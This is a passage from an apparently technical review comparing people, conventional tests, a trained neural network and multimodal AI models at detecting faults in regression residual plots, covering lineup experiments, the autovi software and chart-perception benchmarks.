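The U in this experiment is the curve 2*x*² − 1. With a uniform predictor, the fitted line is too low by about 1.33 at both ends and too high by about 0.67 in the middle. If σ is 1, the formula gives an effect size of about 9 for 50 observations, 18 for 100 and 53 for 300. Li and colleagues report effect sizes as natural logarithms, which here are about 2.2, 2.9 and 4.0.

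They then estimated power by fitting the decisions to reject or not with a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from near zero to one. They fixed the curve at 5% for an effect size of zero, since a test at the 5% level should reject a correct model 5% of the time.

### How often people and tests disagreed

The main conventional test for curvature missing from the model was RESET, which adds powers of the fitted values to the regression and checks whether they improve the fit. The main test for unequal variance was the Breusch-Pagan test, which checks whether the squared residuals depend on the predictors. Both tests and the lineups used the 5% significance level.

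| | Missing curve | Unequal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Lineups with a uniform predictor | 144 | 135 |
| Rejected by the conventional test | 69% | 76% |
| Rejected by people | 32% | 56% |
| Rejected by only one of the two | 37% | 21% |

In nearly all the disagreements, the conventional test rejected a fit and people did not. People never rejected a straight-line fit that RESET had accepted, and they rejected only 46% of those that RESET rejected. For unequal variance, they rejected more than two-thirds of the fits that the Breusch-Pagan test rejected, and one that it accepted. The lineup for that one had only 50 observations but a strong butterfly shape (*b* was 64). The people's p-value was 0.026, and the Breusch-Pagan test's was 0.056, just above the threshold.

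The power curves show the same gap. For missing curves, RESET tends to reject once the logarithm of the effect size is around 2, while people tend to reject at around 3.25, where the effect size is about 3.5 times as large. Since effect size is proportional to the number of observations, people need about 3.5 times as much data to detect the same curve in the same noise. The Breusch-Pagan test tends to reject at a log effect size of around 2.5, and its power is also higher than people's throughout.

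Each conventional test has this advantage only for the fault it is designed to detect. The Breusch-Pagan test had little power to detect missing curves, and even RESET did poorly with the triple-U. By default, RESET uses powers up to four, which are too simple to follow so many turns. Raising the limit to six largely fixes this and does no harm with simpler shapes, but an analyst following the usual recommendation would not know to do so. People, who needed no such setting, found the U most easily, then the S and M about equally, and then the triple-U.

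The distribution of the predictor also strongly affected the power of the conventional tests, but it affected people's power much less. When the model missed a curve, people did almost equally well for all four distributions. When the variance was unequal, they did worse if the predictor was normal or skewed, probably because these distributions leave few points at the edges, where the change in spread is greatest.

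People were slightly better at detecting residuals that fan out from left to right than those that fan out from right to left, although the two shapes are mirror images and the Breusch-Pagan test had the same power for both.

### Are conventional tests too sensitive?

Li and colleagues conclude that conventional tests are too sensitive for practical diagnosis. They argue that no fitted model is exactly right, and that an analyst needs to know about faults that could lead to wrong conclusions. The example plots beside their power curves look acceptable until the logarithm of the effect size reaches 3 or 3.5, which is about where people start to reject. On this view, people's judgement is a better guide to when a fitted model needs work, because conventional tests also detect departures too small to matter.

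Cook's example of almost half a million flights at Seattle's airport supports the concern. The average time between flights differs between the best and worst wind directions with a p-value of at most 10⁻¹⁵, and 31 of the 34 other directions also show significant differences. Cook attributes most of this to the size of the data set, since few of the differences would be useful in practice.

The argument applies less clearly to the experiment, where no data set had more than 300 observations. Every data plot in the main comparison came from a fitted model with a real fault, so all the extra rejections by the conventional tests were correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these could be seen as successes. They say that many of the faults the tests detected would not have significantly affected later analysis, but the experiment did not measure this. They leave how much departure is too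 much to further work.

A less sensitive reader is better only if the faults it misses don't harm the inference being made. Effect size alone can't determine whether they do, as the missing U shows. With 50 observations and σ equal to 1, the U's effect size is about 2.2 on the logarithmic scale. RESET tends to reject at that level, but people usually reject only at a much higher one. Yet predictions at both ends are too low by 1.33 standard deviations of the noise. With 300 observations, the error in the predictions is the same, but people should now see the curve. This U matters little to an analyst who only wants the average slope, however, because it rises equally at both ends and does not bias the slope.

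Whether unequal variance is harmful also depends on what the model is used for. If the residuals fan out to the right with *b* equal to 4 and the predictor is uniform, a nominal 95% confidence interval for the slope would contain the true slope about 93% of the time, which few analysts would worry about. But a nominal 95% prediction interval for a new observation at the wide end would contain it only about 77% of the time. These percentages are about the same with 50 observations as with 300, although the fan is much harder to see with 50.

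People's lower sensitivity also has causes unrelated to how much harm the faults do. Chance variation in the 19 null plots can mislead even an ideal observer. The appendix also shows that power rises as more people judge each lineup, so the 32% rejection rate for missing curves applies to groups of 11. Smaller groups would have rejected less often, even though the faults would have been just as important.

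People also behave differently from a conventional test with a stricter threshold. When Li and colleagues lowered the significance level of the conventional tests, the tests stopped rejecting some of the models that people rejected. People and the stricter tests agreed fairly closely on missing curves but less closely on unequal variance. Some of the mismatch must come from chance in the lineups, and some may come from people responding to features that the tests ignore. It is unknown whether those features are the harmful ones. Researchers could find out by calculating the bias and interval coverage that each simulated fault causes, then checking whether people's rejections or the tests' rejections track them better.

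Lineups are more useful when the analyst doesn't know what kind of fault to expect, or when contaminated data violate the assumptions of a conventional test. There is less reason to use them when a suitable test exists for the suspected fault, because the analyst can then estimate the fault's size and decide whether it matters, instead of relying on people to overlook small faults.

### A human baseline for AI

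Li and colleagues have published the individual responses in an R package called *visage*. Researchers can use them to calculate how often a person finds the data plot at each effect size, for each shape and sample size. These individual success rates are the fairest comparison for a single multimodal model. The rejection rates in the table would be the wrong comparison, because a rejection means that enough people in a group of 11 chose the data plot for the result to be significant.

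Overall accuracy would hide differences between residual patterns. If a multimodal model matched people on the U but failed on the butterfly, its average might still be fairly high even though it missed most cases of unequal variance. The pattern of errors may also show how similarly people and AI models read plots. For example, researchers could check whether models share people's slight preference for fans that open to the right.

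A multimodal model could, however, be a better detector of faults than people. The conventional tests found many faults that people missed, so the information was in the data. If a model found more of them, the analyst could still decide that a particular fault was harmless.

The reasons people gave for their choices are a second baseline. In the mixed-effects experiment, participants could cite the spread, an outlier, a trend, asymmetry or something else, and the researchers could check which reasons went with correct choices. These reasons describe what participants noticed in the picture, but they aren't diagnoses of the fitted model. "Spread" was a useful answer for the London schools, but participants didn't have to say that the model needed a separate slope for each school, and without labels they could hardly have known that the lines were schools. Explaining a choice in statistical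 terms is a harder task, and these experiments provide no human score for it to compare with a multimodal model's.

Most participants were probably not analysts. In Li and colleagues' experiment, about 12% had a master's degree or doctorate, and 57% had never taken part in a study involving data visualization. This may not matter much for choosing a panel, because education had little effect on success in Majumder and colleagues' experiments. It matters more for diagnosis, because someone can see that the points in one panel follow a curve without knowing that a curve suggests the model is missing a term.

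The task also differs from what analysts do at work. An analyst usually looks at one plot, knows what the variables mean, and has to decide whether anything is wrong. Participants in a lineup experiment are asked to pick the most different of 20 plots. Results may not carry over between tasks, even similar ones. *Beware of Validation by Eye* (2024) found that people were less accurate when judging whether a line already drawn through a scatterplot had the right slope than when fitting the line themselves.

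Li and colleagues let participants answer that no panel stood out, but they put the button for this in a corner, in smaller type, to discourage people from using it to skip difficult lineups. That was sensible for measuring power, but it makes the responses a poor guide to how often people would report a fault if nobody had asked them to find one.

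## Neural networks trained to read residual plots

Li and colleagues needed 443 people to judge their lineups, which is feasible for an experiment but not for an analyst who fits dozens of regressions a week. They have since trained a neural network to read the plots instead. It is much smaller than a multimodal model and can't describe the plots. But if it can detect a fault in a regression from a plot, the image is probably not the reason a multimodal model misses the same fault.

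### Earlier attempts

Statisticians have used computers to summarise scatterplots since the 1980s with scagnostics, formulas that measure features such as stripes, clumps and outlying points. A fixed list of formulas may miss what distinguishes a particular plot, so later researchers used convolutional networks, which learn their own features by passing small windows over many example images.

*Human vs computer* (Cook, 2018) describes a network that Cook's student Shuofan Zhang trained to tell scatterplots with a linear trend from those without one. Zhang simulated 200,000 plots of each kind, saved as 150 × 150 pixel images, and tested the network on the data plots from 70 of Majumder and colleagues' slope lineups. The network was nearly as accurate as people, although its task was harder because people saw each data plot among 19 null plots and the network saw it alone. In another experiment,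 on unequal variance, the network outperformed people, but there were few human judgements to compare it with.

*Computer Vision and Metrics Learning for Hypothesis Testing* (2019) reported a clearer success with Q-Q plots. Its network used them to detect non-normal data better than six widely used tests did, and the paper suggested trying residual plots next.

### Scoring one plot at a time

Li and colleagues' final network takes a single plot of residuals against fitted values, always drawn in the same style and reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, and returns a number. In a pilot study, they had tried a network that chose a panel from a whole lineup, but a lineup makes a large image and the network performed poorly.

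That number estimates how far the actual distribution of the residuals is from the distribution they would have if the fitted model were correct:

$$D = \log(1 + D_{KL}), \qquad D_{KL} = \int p(e)\,\log\frac{p(e)}{q(e)}\,de$$

Here *e* is the full set of residuals, *p* is their probability density under a correct fitted model, and *q* is their actual density. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also provided the effect sizes in the human experiment. Adding 1 before taking the logarithm makes the distance zero for a correct fitted model. Except when faults are weak, *D* is close to the logarithmic effect sizes reported for that experiment.

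The divergence depends on the order of *p* and *q*. The formula above applies when the errors are normal, but the researchers' simulation for non-normal errors reverses the order, so the distances for these faults are not on quite the same scale.

Calculating *D* requires knowing how the data arose, so the researchers trained the network on simulated data, with 80,000 plots for training and 8,000 for testing. The faults included missing curves of 17 shapes, fans and butterflies of varying strength, and errors from discrete, uniform and lognormal distributions. Some plots combined several faults, and some regressions had two predictors. The researchers divided the range of *D* from 0 to 7 into 50 bins and kept simulating until every bin was full, so weak and strong faults appeared equally often. Correct fitted models all have a *D* of zero, so they shared one bin and account for only 155 of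 the test plots, about 2%.

The network adapts VGG16, an image-recognition design from 2014. Besides the image, it receives the number of observations and four scagnostics. *Software for Automated Residual Plot Assessment* explains that overlapping points can hide a pattern and that extra inputs, such as the number of observations, can help. An automated search for the best settings could have dropped these five inputs but kept them at every image size.

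### From a score to a decision

A null plot has a true distance of zero, but the network usually gives it a score above one, because chance patterns and skewed predictors can look like faults. Li and colleagues therefore compare the data plot's score with the scores of null plots from the same fitted model. They recommend at least 100 null plots, and more if a few of them score very high. The p-value counts the data plot along with the null plots:

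$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null plots scoring at least as high as the data plot}}{1 + \text{number of null plots}}$$

One of Li and colleagues' examples fits a straight line to the stopping distances of 50 cars at various speeds. The data plot scores 3.16, against an average of 1.27 for 100 null plots. The p-value is 0.0396, or 4/101, which means that three null plots scored at least as high as the data plot. The test narrowly rejects the straight line, but the result depends on which null plots the software drew. If 3% of all possible null plots score that high, almost one run in five would produce a p-value above 0.05.

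Bootstrapping shows how much the score depends on the particular cars in the data. The software draws 50 cars at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, refits the line and scores the new residual plot. It does this 100 times. The 95th percentile of the null scores is 2.66, and between half and three-quarters of the refitted lines score above it. The evidence against the straight line is therefore fairly fragile. By contrast, *autovi* (Li, 2024) reports a score of 6.48 for a regression of Boston house prices whose residuals form a clear U. The 95th percentile of the null scores for that regression is only 1.53, and half of the bootstrapped scores lie between 5.96 and 6.61.

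The software also reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common scores near 3.16 are among the bootstrapped plots than among the null plots. The ratio for the cars is 11.67. This does not mean the odds are nearly 12 to 1 that the straight line is wrong, because the bootstrapped plots come from the same 50 cars, and their scores tend to be close to the original score whether or not that score was a fluke.

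For a quicker check without null plots, Li and colleagues propose a Model Violations Index, which adds 10 to the score and subtracts the logarithm of the number of observations. This nearly removes the effect of sample size. Calculated from the true distances, the index for the missing U with a noise standard deviation of 1 is 8.3 or 8.4 with 50, 100 or 300 observations. It should be nearly constant, because the fault causes the same prediction error in all three cases. The index is a better guide to the size of a fault than to its visibility. The researchers describe patterns with an index above 8 as easy for people to see, but in their experiment people usually missed faults as strong as this U with 50 observations.

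### Accuracy by type of fault

On the 8,000 test plots, the network's estimates differ from the true distance by 0.43 on average and account for 90% of its variation. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.43 means the estimated effect size is off by a factor of about 1.5. The thesis version of Li and colleagues' study breaks down the error by fault, using root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

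| Fault | Test plots | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 1.27 |
| Missing curve | 2,218 | 0.79 |
| Unequal variance | 1,067 | 0.60 |
| Non-normal errors | 1,111 | 0.32 |
| Missing curve and unequal variance | 985 | 0.75 |
| Missing curve and non-normal errors | 928 | 0.60 |
| Unequal variance and non-normal errors | 819 | 0.49 |
| All three | 717 | 0.62 |

The large error for correct fitted models is a serious problem only if the raw score is used alone. Null plots score too high in the same way, so comparing a plot's score with theirs corrects for the error.

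The network is least accurate at scoring regressions that leave out a curve, and the researchers trace much of that error to regressions with two predictors. The extra inputs may partly explain the low error for non-normality. Uniformly distributed errors, for example, have the same shape however widely they spread, so their distance depends almost entirely on the number of observations. The network receives that number as an input, so it has little left to estimate once it has recognised the shape.

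The network does somewhat worse on the data plots from the human experiment. Its scores account for 77% of the variation in distance when the fitted model misses a curve and 85% when the variance is unequal.

### Comparison with people and conventional tests

To compare the network with people, Li and colleagues had it score all 20 panels of each lineup from their human experiment and counted a rejection when the data plot scored highest. People choose from a lineup in a similar way. In one of the slope lineups in Cook's lecture, 11 of 19 people chose the null plot that happened to have the strongest trend, and none chose the data plot.

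The network's decision matched that of the Breusch-Pagan test in 86% of the 540 lineups with unequal variance, and that of RESET in 80% of the 576 lineups with a missing curve. It matched people's decisions in only 68% and 67% of these lineups, respectively. This is striking because the network and the people had the same null plots, including any that looked odd by chance, while the conventional tests used none. In many lineups, the network and the conventional test both rejected but people did not.

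In the fitted power curves, the network falls between people and the conventional tests for both kinds of fault. However, these curves cannot cross, because each must start at 5% at a distance of zero and has only one adjustable number, its steepness. In the individual decisions, the network rejected less often than the conventional tests at distances below 2 but more often between 2 and 4. Above 4, both rejected nearly every time, whereas people did so only above about 5.

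The network's low sensitivity to small faults is partly due to having only 19 null plots for comparison. It should detect these faults more often with 100 null plots, the software's default.

In a few lineups, nearly everyone picked the data plot even though the network scored a null plot higher. Examining those lineups might reveal features that people notice but the network underweights.

### Disagreements over single plots

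The network and a conventional test disagree in one case where skewed predictors cause a harmless triangle in the residual plot. The Breusch-Pagan test rejects the fitted model with a p-value of 0.0457. The network scores the data plot well below the 95th percentile of scores for 200 null plots, which show the same triangle. Most of the bootstrapped plots also pass.

The network is right here, and Li and colleagues attribute the test's mistake to its inability to use null plots. But any test at the 5% level rejects one in 20 correct models, and this p-value is only just below the threshold. One example can't show that the network raises fewer false alarms than the test. The network's comparison with null plots is also designed to produce a 5% error rate.

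A second example uses an artificial data set whose residuals form the outline of a dinosaur. Neither RESET nor the Breusch-Pagan test rejects the fitted model, with p-values of 0.742 and 0.36. The network does reject it, although its training data included no such drawing, which suggests that it can respond to some patterns it was never trained on. However, the dinosaur also makes the residuals non-normal, and the training data did include non-normal residuals. The Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard test for normality, also rejects the model, with a p-value of about 0.00009. An analyst who ran all three tests would have known that something was wrong, but would have had to look at the plot to see the pattern.

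### The autovi software

In June 2026, Li and colleagues described autovi, a package for the statistical language R that lets analysts use the network, and a web version for people who don't use R. The software calls the network's score "visual signal strength". The name could mislead, because the network learned from calculated distances, not human judgements of how visible a pattern was.

An analyst using the package passes it a fitted regression, and it draws and scores the plots. The web version accepts a table of residuals and fitted values, or a ready-made lineup in the same form, in which case the user has to mark the real data. For a lineup, it then shows:

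- a table with the score of every plot and the rank of the data plot, with the p-value below it
- the lineup itself, so that the user can check whether the data plot looks different
- the distributions of the null and bootstrapped scores
- an attention map, which shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel.

The attention map for the dinosaur traces its outline, which is good evidence that the network responds to the drawing. The map for the harmless triangle highlights two of its corners, even though the fitted model has no fault. The map shows only what influenced the score, but an analyst might mistake the corners for the location of a fault.

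The supplied network is for linear regression, and it does not read Q-Q plots or plots of residuals against a single predictor. Users can apply it to other fitted models if the null plots look like those of a good linear regression, a shapeless band around zero. Li and colleagues show this with a regression for counts that omits a squared term. The data plot forms a U and scores 4.88, higher than all 100 null plots. The network would not suit regressions for yes-or-no outcomes, because their raw residuals form two bands even when the model is correct. The researchers advise users to train their own network for such cases.

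*Conclusion and future plans*, the final chapter of the thesis behind this work, adds that the network may still be too sensitive, rejecting fitted models that have only minor problems. It also suggests trying newer network designs. Li and colleagues recommend that analysts keep reading residual plots themselves where they can.

### Is the evidence in the image?

The network's success at 32 × 32 pixels suggests that residual plots don't have to be sharp to be readable. Larger images did not reduce the root mean square error, which was 0.66 at 32 × 32, 0.67 at 64 × 64 and 0.69 at 128 × 128. At the smallest size, a 20-panel lineup in four rows of five would measure only 160 × 128 pixels. If a multimodal model chooses the wrong panel in a sharper version of a lineup that the network solves, poor image quality is unlikely to be the reason.

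The five extra numbers weaken this argument a little because they come from the data, not the image, and Li and colleagues do not report how the network performs without them. Zhang's network used only pixels and still read linear trends nearly as well as people, but a trend is simpler than most residual patterns. Retraining the newer network on images alone would show whether it needs the numbers. Researchers could then test multimodal models on lineups in which the image-only network reliably finds the data plot.

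The failed pilot with whole lineups suggests also giving a multimodal model the same plots one at a time. The model might be able to read each plot but struggle to compare 20 of them in one image. Testing it both ways would help distinguish trouble reading plots from trouble comparing them.

The network's task is also easier than a multimodal model's in one respect, because the software redraws every plot in the style used for training. Networks of this type can be very sensitive to changes in style. *Generalization of CNNs on Relational Reasoning with Bar Charts* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and convolutional networks judged the ratio between two bars. The networks beat people only when the test charts had the same visual design as the training charts. Changes unrelated to the two bars could make the networks less accurate, whereas people responded mainly to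 the bars' lengths. Li and colleagues' network might fail in the same way on a screenshot from a published paper, with its own colours, gridlines and point sizes. An analyst might give a multimodal model just this sort of image.

The network gives a score without naming the problem, so it can't confabulate a diagnosis. A curved pattern and a fan-shaped one of equal strength should receive the same score, so the analyst still has to decide whether to add a term or allow for unequal variance.

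## Perception experiments on general multimodal models

A small network trained only on residual plots can score them from tiny images, but a general multimodal model must rely on what it learned about images in general. Researchers have tested many of the skills it would need, from locating a single point to finding the odd one out in a set.

### Position, length and angle

In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill proposed that people read charts by combining a few elementary perceptual tasks, such as judging a position, a length or an angle. Research on how well people do this goes by the name of graphical perception. In their best-known experiments, participants looked at two marked parts of a chart and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. Cleveland and McGill scored each estimate as

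$$\log_2\!\left(\lvert \text{judged} - \text{true} \rvert + \tfrac{1}{8}\right)$$

with both values in percent. The logarithm keeps a few wild guesses from dominating the average, and the added eighth keeps the score defined when an estimate is exactly right.

People did best when both parts were bars on the same baseline and they only had to compare positions along a common scale. Their average score on this easiest version was 1.4, equivalent to an error of about 2.5 percentage points. On the hardest version, where they compared the lengths of segments inside stacked bars, it was 2.72, or about 6.5 points. Angles were also harder to judge than positions, with errors of about 4 points for pie charts and 2 for bar charts. The full ranking is position first, then length, direction and angle, then area, with volume and shading near the bottom. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) counts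 hundreds of later publications in this tradition, including a repeat on Mechanical Turk that largely confirmed the ranking.

Residual plots show values by position, which people judge best. But each panel in a lineup has its own axes, so comparing the point clouds in two panels means judging positions on separate scales, which Cleveland and McGill ranked second to judging positions on a common scale.

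### Repeating the experiments with multimodal models

The early replications used models from 2024. *Understanding Graphical Perception in Data Visualization through Zero-shot Prompting of Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o-mini on seven of these tasks, with 45 charts for each. With the simplest prompt, the model correctly named the smaller of two marked segments 81% of the time, and it made most of its errors on the tasks that people find hard. The rank correlation between task difficulty for the model and for people was 0.90.

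That agreement fell to 0.18 when the researchers coloured all the bars instead of only the two to be compared. With no colour, accuracy fell to 47%, no better than chance. When the model estimated percentages, its errors did not differ detectably between tasks, whereas people's do. A high correlation across seven tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model reads charts as people do.

Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ‘Graphical Perception’ with Multimodal LLMs*, repeated five classic experiments with GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2-Vision. They conclude that the models beat people at comparing bars, but their results suggest the opposite. The human scores are in percentage points, while the prompts told the models to answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' average errors in the position and length experiment were between 0.17 and 0.29, which almost certainly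 means 17 to 29 percentage points, several times as large as people's errors. Errors of 0.17 to 0.29 percentage points would be smaller than a pixel, because the images were only 100 pixels across and one pixel is at least 1% of any bar.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, drew 1,000 small data sets as 14 kinds of chart and asked the same ten types of question about each. GPT-4o answered 75% of the questions about scatter plots correctly when the values were printed on the chart, and 41% when they weren't. The lower figure is the relevant one for residual plots, which don't print their values. Accuracy fell further, from 41% to 24%, when the size of each mark varied along with its position, even though this only repeated the same information.

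The researchers also mapped which parts of the image influenced the answers of InternVL2, an open model. In 34 of 100 bar charts without printed values, the model relied on the right part of the chart but gave the wrong number. It missed the right part in only 14.

Newer models have largely overcome the difficulty of reading single values. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o gave the exact coordinates of a point in a simple scatter plot 86% of the time, and GPT-5 100%. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 score perfectly on most question types in a standard chart-reading test for people.

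### Where the errors arise

In a typical multimodal model, a vision encoder processes the image and an adapter passes the result to a language model. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the encoder lost the position of a point, the language model failed to extract it, or the reasoning went wrong afterwards.

Tartaglini and colleagues built a set of tests called FUGU (Fundamentals of Graph Understanding) to separate these possibilities. It has 3,968 questions about 768 scatter plots of one to 16 points. A model has to count the points, locate one of them, give the distance between two, identify the highest or lowest, or find the mean. The main analysis requires access to a model's internal activity, so it covers three open models, LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. All three always counted correctly when a plot had one point and never did when it had 16.

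The researchers first used activation patching to find where the encoder holds the information. They ran a model on two slightly different plots and copied part of the encoder's activity from the first run into the second. If the answer switched to the one that fitted the first plot, the copied part must have carried the information. In the earliest layer, copying only the activity for image patches that contained points switched the answer every time. In deeper layers, some of the information had spread to patches without points.

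They then used linear probes to check whether the information reached the language model intact. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to a model's internal activity, that predicts something about the image. Probes on the encoder recovered the coordinates of points with 100% accuracy, including combinations of coordinates absent from the probes' training data. Probes on the language model were less accurate, sharply so for LLaVA-OneVision. The encoder therefore had the right positions even when the answer was wrong, which suggests that the main bottleneck is passing them to the language model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a probe can find information that the model never uses, and the language model may hold positions in a form that a linear formula can't read.

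Finally, Tartaglini and colleagues checked the models' reasoning. When they asked LLaMA-3.2 to list the coordinates of every point, its accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on the most crowded. When they gave LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates to start from, both models' answers improved a great deal. Most of their reasoning from the coordinates was evidently sound, though both still made some mistakes.

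However, an analyst reading a residual plot looks at the shape of the whole cloud and rarely needs the coordinates of a point. On tasks of this kind, the result reversed. The researchers drew scatter plots of 16 to 128 points and asked whether the correlation was above 0.5, which of two clusters a marked point belonged to, which type of curve fitted best, and which point was an outlier. The three models did worse on all four tasks when given the true coordinates than when given the picture alone, even though the coordinates contained all the information in the plot.

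| Task | Chance | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of one point | near 0% | 86% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Correlation above or below 0.5 | 50% | 85% | 83% | 81% |
| Cluster membership | 50% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Type of curve (four options) | 25% | 77% | 81% | 71% |
| Outlier | near 0% | 57% | 82% | 89% |

GPT-5 located single points perfectly but was no better than GPT-4o at judging correlation. Locating points and judging the cloud as a whole therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and a good score on a benchmark of point reading is only weak evidence that a model can judge the cloud. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because nobody can reliably classify a plot whose correlation is close to 0.5.

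Of these tasks, naming the type of curve is the closest to finding a missing curve in a regression, and GPT-5 got it wrong about a fifth of the time. The task is harder than diagnosis requires, because an analyst mostly needs to know that the residuals bend, and exponential and quadratic curves can look much alike over a short range.

### Blank and mismatched charts

Getting a question about a plot right does not prove that a model used the plot. Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025), in *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, addressed this with two controls. They gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 data sets containing clusters, a parabola or an outlier, and asked for trends, patterns and features of interest without saying what to look for. Each data set appeared under five conditions:

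1. the numbers alone
2. the numbers with a blank white image
3. the numbers with a scatter plot of different data, which lacked the pattern
4. the numbers with the correct scatter plot
5. the correct scatter plot alone.

With 100 data sets at each of four levels of difficulty for each pattern, this made 12,000 trials.

A model that does better in the fourth condition than in the first may have read the chart, but receiving any image at all might also have changed how it answered. Even a blank image made GPT-4.1's answers shorter. The blank image measures that effect on its own. The mismatched chart tests a subtler explanation, that seeing any scatter plot prompts a model to consider clusters and trends. If so, the wrong chart would help about as much as the right one.

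Both models were clearly using the content of the image, since only the correct plot improved their answers. When the data had four or five clusters, GPT-4.1 was at least 2.3 times as likely to count them correctly with the correct plot as without it, and Claude 3.5 at least 1.7 times. The blank image did not help, and the mismatched plot gave the worst results. For the parabolas, a misleading straight-line plot led to fewer than half as many correct answers as any other condition, even though the models were also given the true numbers.

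The models were much worse at noticing that something was wrong. In the cluster task, they mentioned the mismatch between the chart and the numbers in only 7 of 800 trials. If an analyst had pasted in the wrong residual plot, the models would probably have diagnosed it without pointing out the mistake.

In some failures, the model saw a pattern but misnamed it. The scoring for parabolas accepted words such as "quadratic" or "concave" but not "curved" or "nonlinear". On the subtlest parabolas, where the curve had barely begun to turn down, Claude 3.5 almost never gave an accepted answer from the correct plot. In 91% of its responses it mentioned a logarithmic, logistic or sigmoid curve instead. It had seen the bend but picked the wrong family of curve, an answer that would still have been useful to someone checking a straight-line fit.

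GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 are old models now, but the controls can also be used with residual plots. A researcher could ask a model the same question about a plot with a bend, a blank image and a plot from a correct fit. A model that detects the bend should report it only for the first. The blank image is still worth including for newer models. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) asked newer models about deliberately blurred parts of scientific figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases, but most of the others rarely did.

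### Finding the odd one out

A lineup is an odd-one-out search, a task psychologists have used for decades to study attention. People find a red letter among black ones at once, however many black ones there are. Finding a red T among black Ts and red Ls takes longer with every letter added, because neither colour nor shape alone identifies it.

Models from 2024 could often detect a simple difference. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), GPT-4o located a circle of a clearly different size 83% of the time, regardless of how many other circles there were. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the feature that set one object apart. On a combined measure of misses and false reports, GPT-4o scored 89 out of 100 for computer-drawn grids but only 48 for photographs, where an object can differ in several ways at once. Models did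 not have to locate the odd object in this test, whereas a lineup requires only that they locate the odd plot.

In *OddGridBench*, Weng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate the odd icon in a grid. Each grid has five to nine rows and columns of icons, identical except for one that differs slightly in one or more of colour, size, rotation and position. The prompt specified the kind of difference.

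| Observer | Colour | Size | Rotation | Position | All grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% | 10% | 21% | 5% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 10% | 26% | 7% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 85% | 40% | 53% | 39% | 68% |
| People | 91% | 69% | 83% | 78% | 87% |

The weakness in judging position and size is worrying for residual plots, which convey all their information through the positions of points. However, the test may understate GPT-5's ability, because Weng and colleagues ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting and told all the models that the task did not need lengthy reasoning.

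Some wrong answers also came from models that had noticed the odd icon but miscounted the rows or columns. When the researchers accepted neighbouring cells as correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49% to 61% and a small Qwen model's rose from 52% to 74%. Luck explains part of these gains, since a random wrong guess on a seven-by-seven grid lands next to the right cell about 13% of the time. That would account for roughly half of Gemini's gain but less than a third of Qwen's. Printing row and column numbers on the image also helped both models. A lineup should therefore have a clear number on every panel, and the model should answer with that number.

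Training can remove much of the weakness. A Qwen model with two billion parameters improved from 17% to 83%, close to the human score, after training on 30,000 similar grids with larger rewards for wrong answers that were closer to the correct one. Tartaglini and colleagues had found that their three models still got 14% to 22% of questions about scatter plots wrong after training on 100,000 examples, and they suspected basic limits in the design of such models. The grid result shows that a low score today need not reflect such a limit, at least for simple differences between icons.

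### Large displays and invented differences

The number of items matters too. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people and three lightweight models from 2025 the same displays of 4 to 256 shapes and asked whether a plain yellow square or cube was present. Conditions in which people made more errors also tended to produce more errors in the models (rank correlation 0.82). But when the search was hard, the models tended to give the same answer almost regardless of the image, nearly always "absent" in one condition and "present" in another. Measuring their accuracy only on displays with a target would therefore have been seriously misleading.

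Frontier models now perform well on displays the size of a lineup. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on displays of up to 32 letters or bars. In the largest displays, both were 98% accurate at finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts, while GPT-4o was at chance. The two newer models still found the T after Wick blurred the letters to smears a few pixels wide, which fits the trained network's success with very small residual plots.

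Claude failed at one task, confirming that a set of vertical bars contained no tilted one. It was right in 51 of 100 displays and reported a tilted bar that wasn't there in the rest. GPT-5.5 was right in all 100. It wrote more than three times as much reasoning on this task as on the reverse one, confirming that a set of tilted bars contained no vertical one. Claude's setting let it choose how long to think, and it hardly reasoned at all. A different setting might have prevented the errors. The question's mention of a tilted bar may also have contributed to them.

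In a null-only lineup, the right answer is that nothing stands out. *DiffSpot* (2026) included a similar control by making about 11% of its 4,400 pairs of web-page screenshots identical. GPT-5.4 reported a difference in fewer than 1% of the identical pairs and Gemini 3 Flash in about 9%. But GPT-5.4 also missed many real changes, finding only 49% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones.

Models do much better when they can choose from a list. In *VDiff-Bench* (2026), a multiple-choice test of differences between images, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.6%, whereas in *DiffSpot* it found 60.5% of the easy changes and 22.7% of the hard ones. The images differ, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, a model will probably score higher on a residual-plot test that offers "missing curve" and "unequal variance" as options than on one that asks an open question.

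### Many panels and second readings

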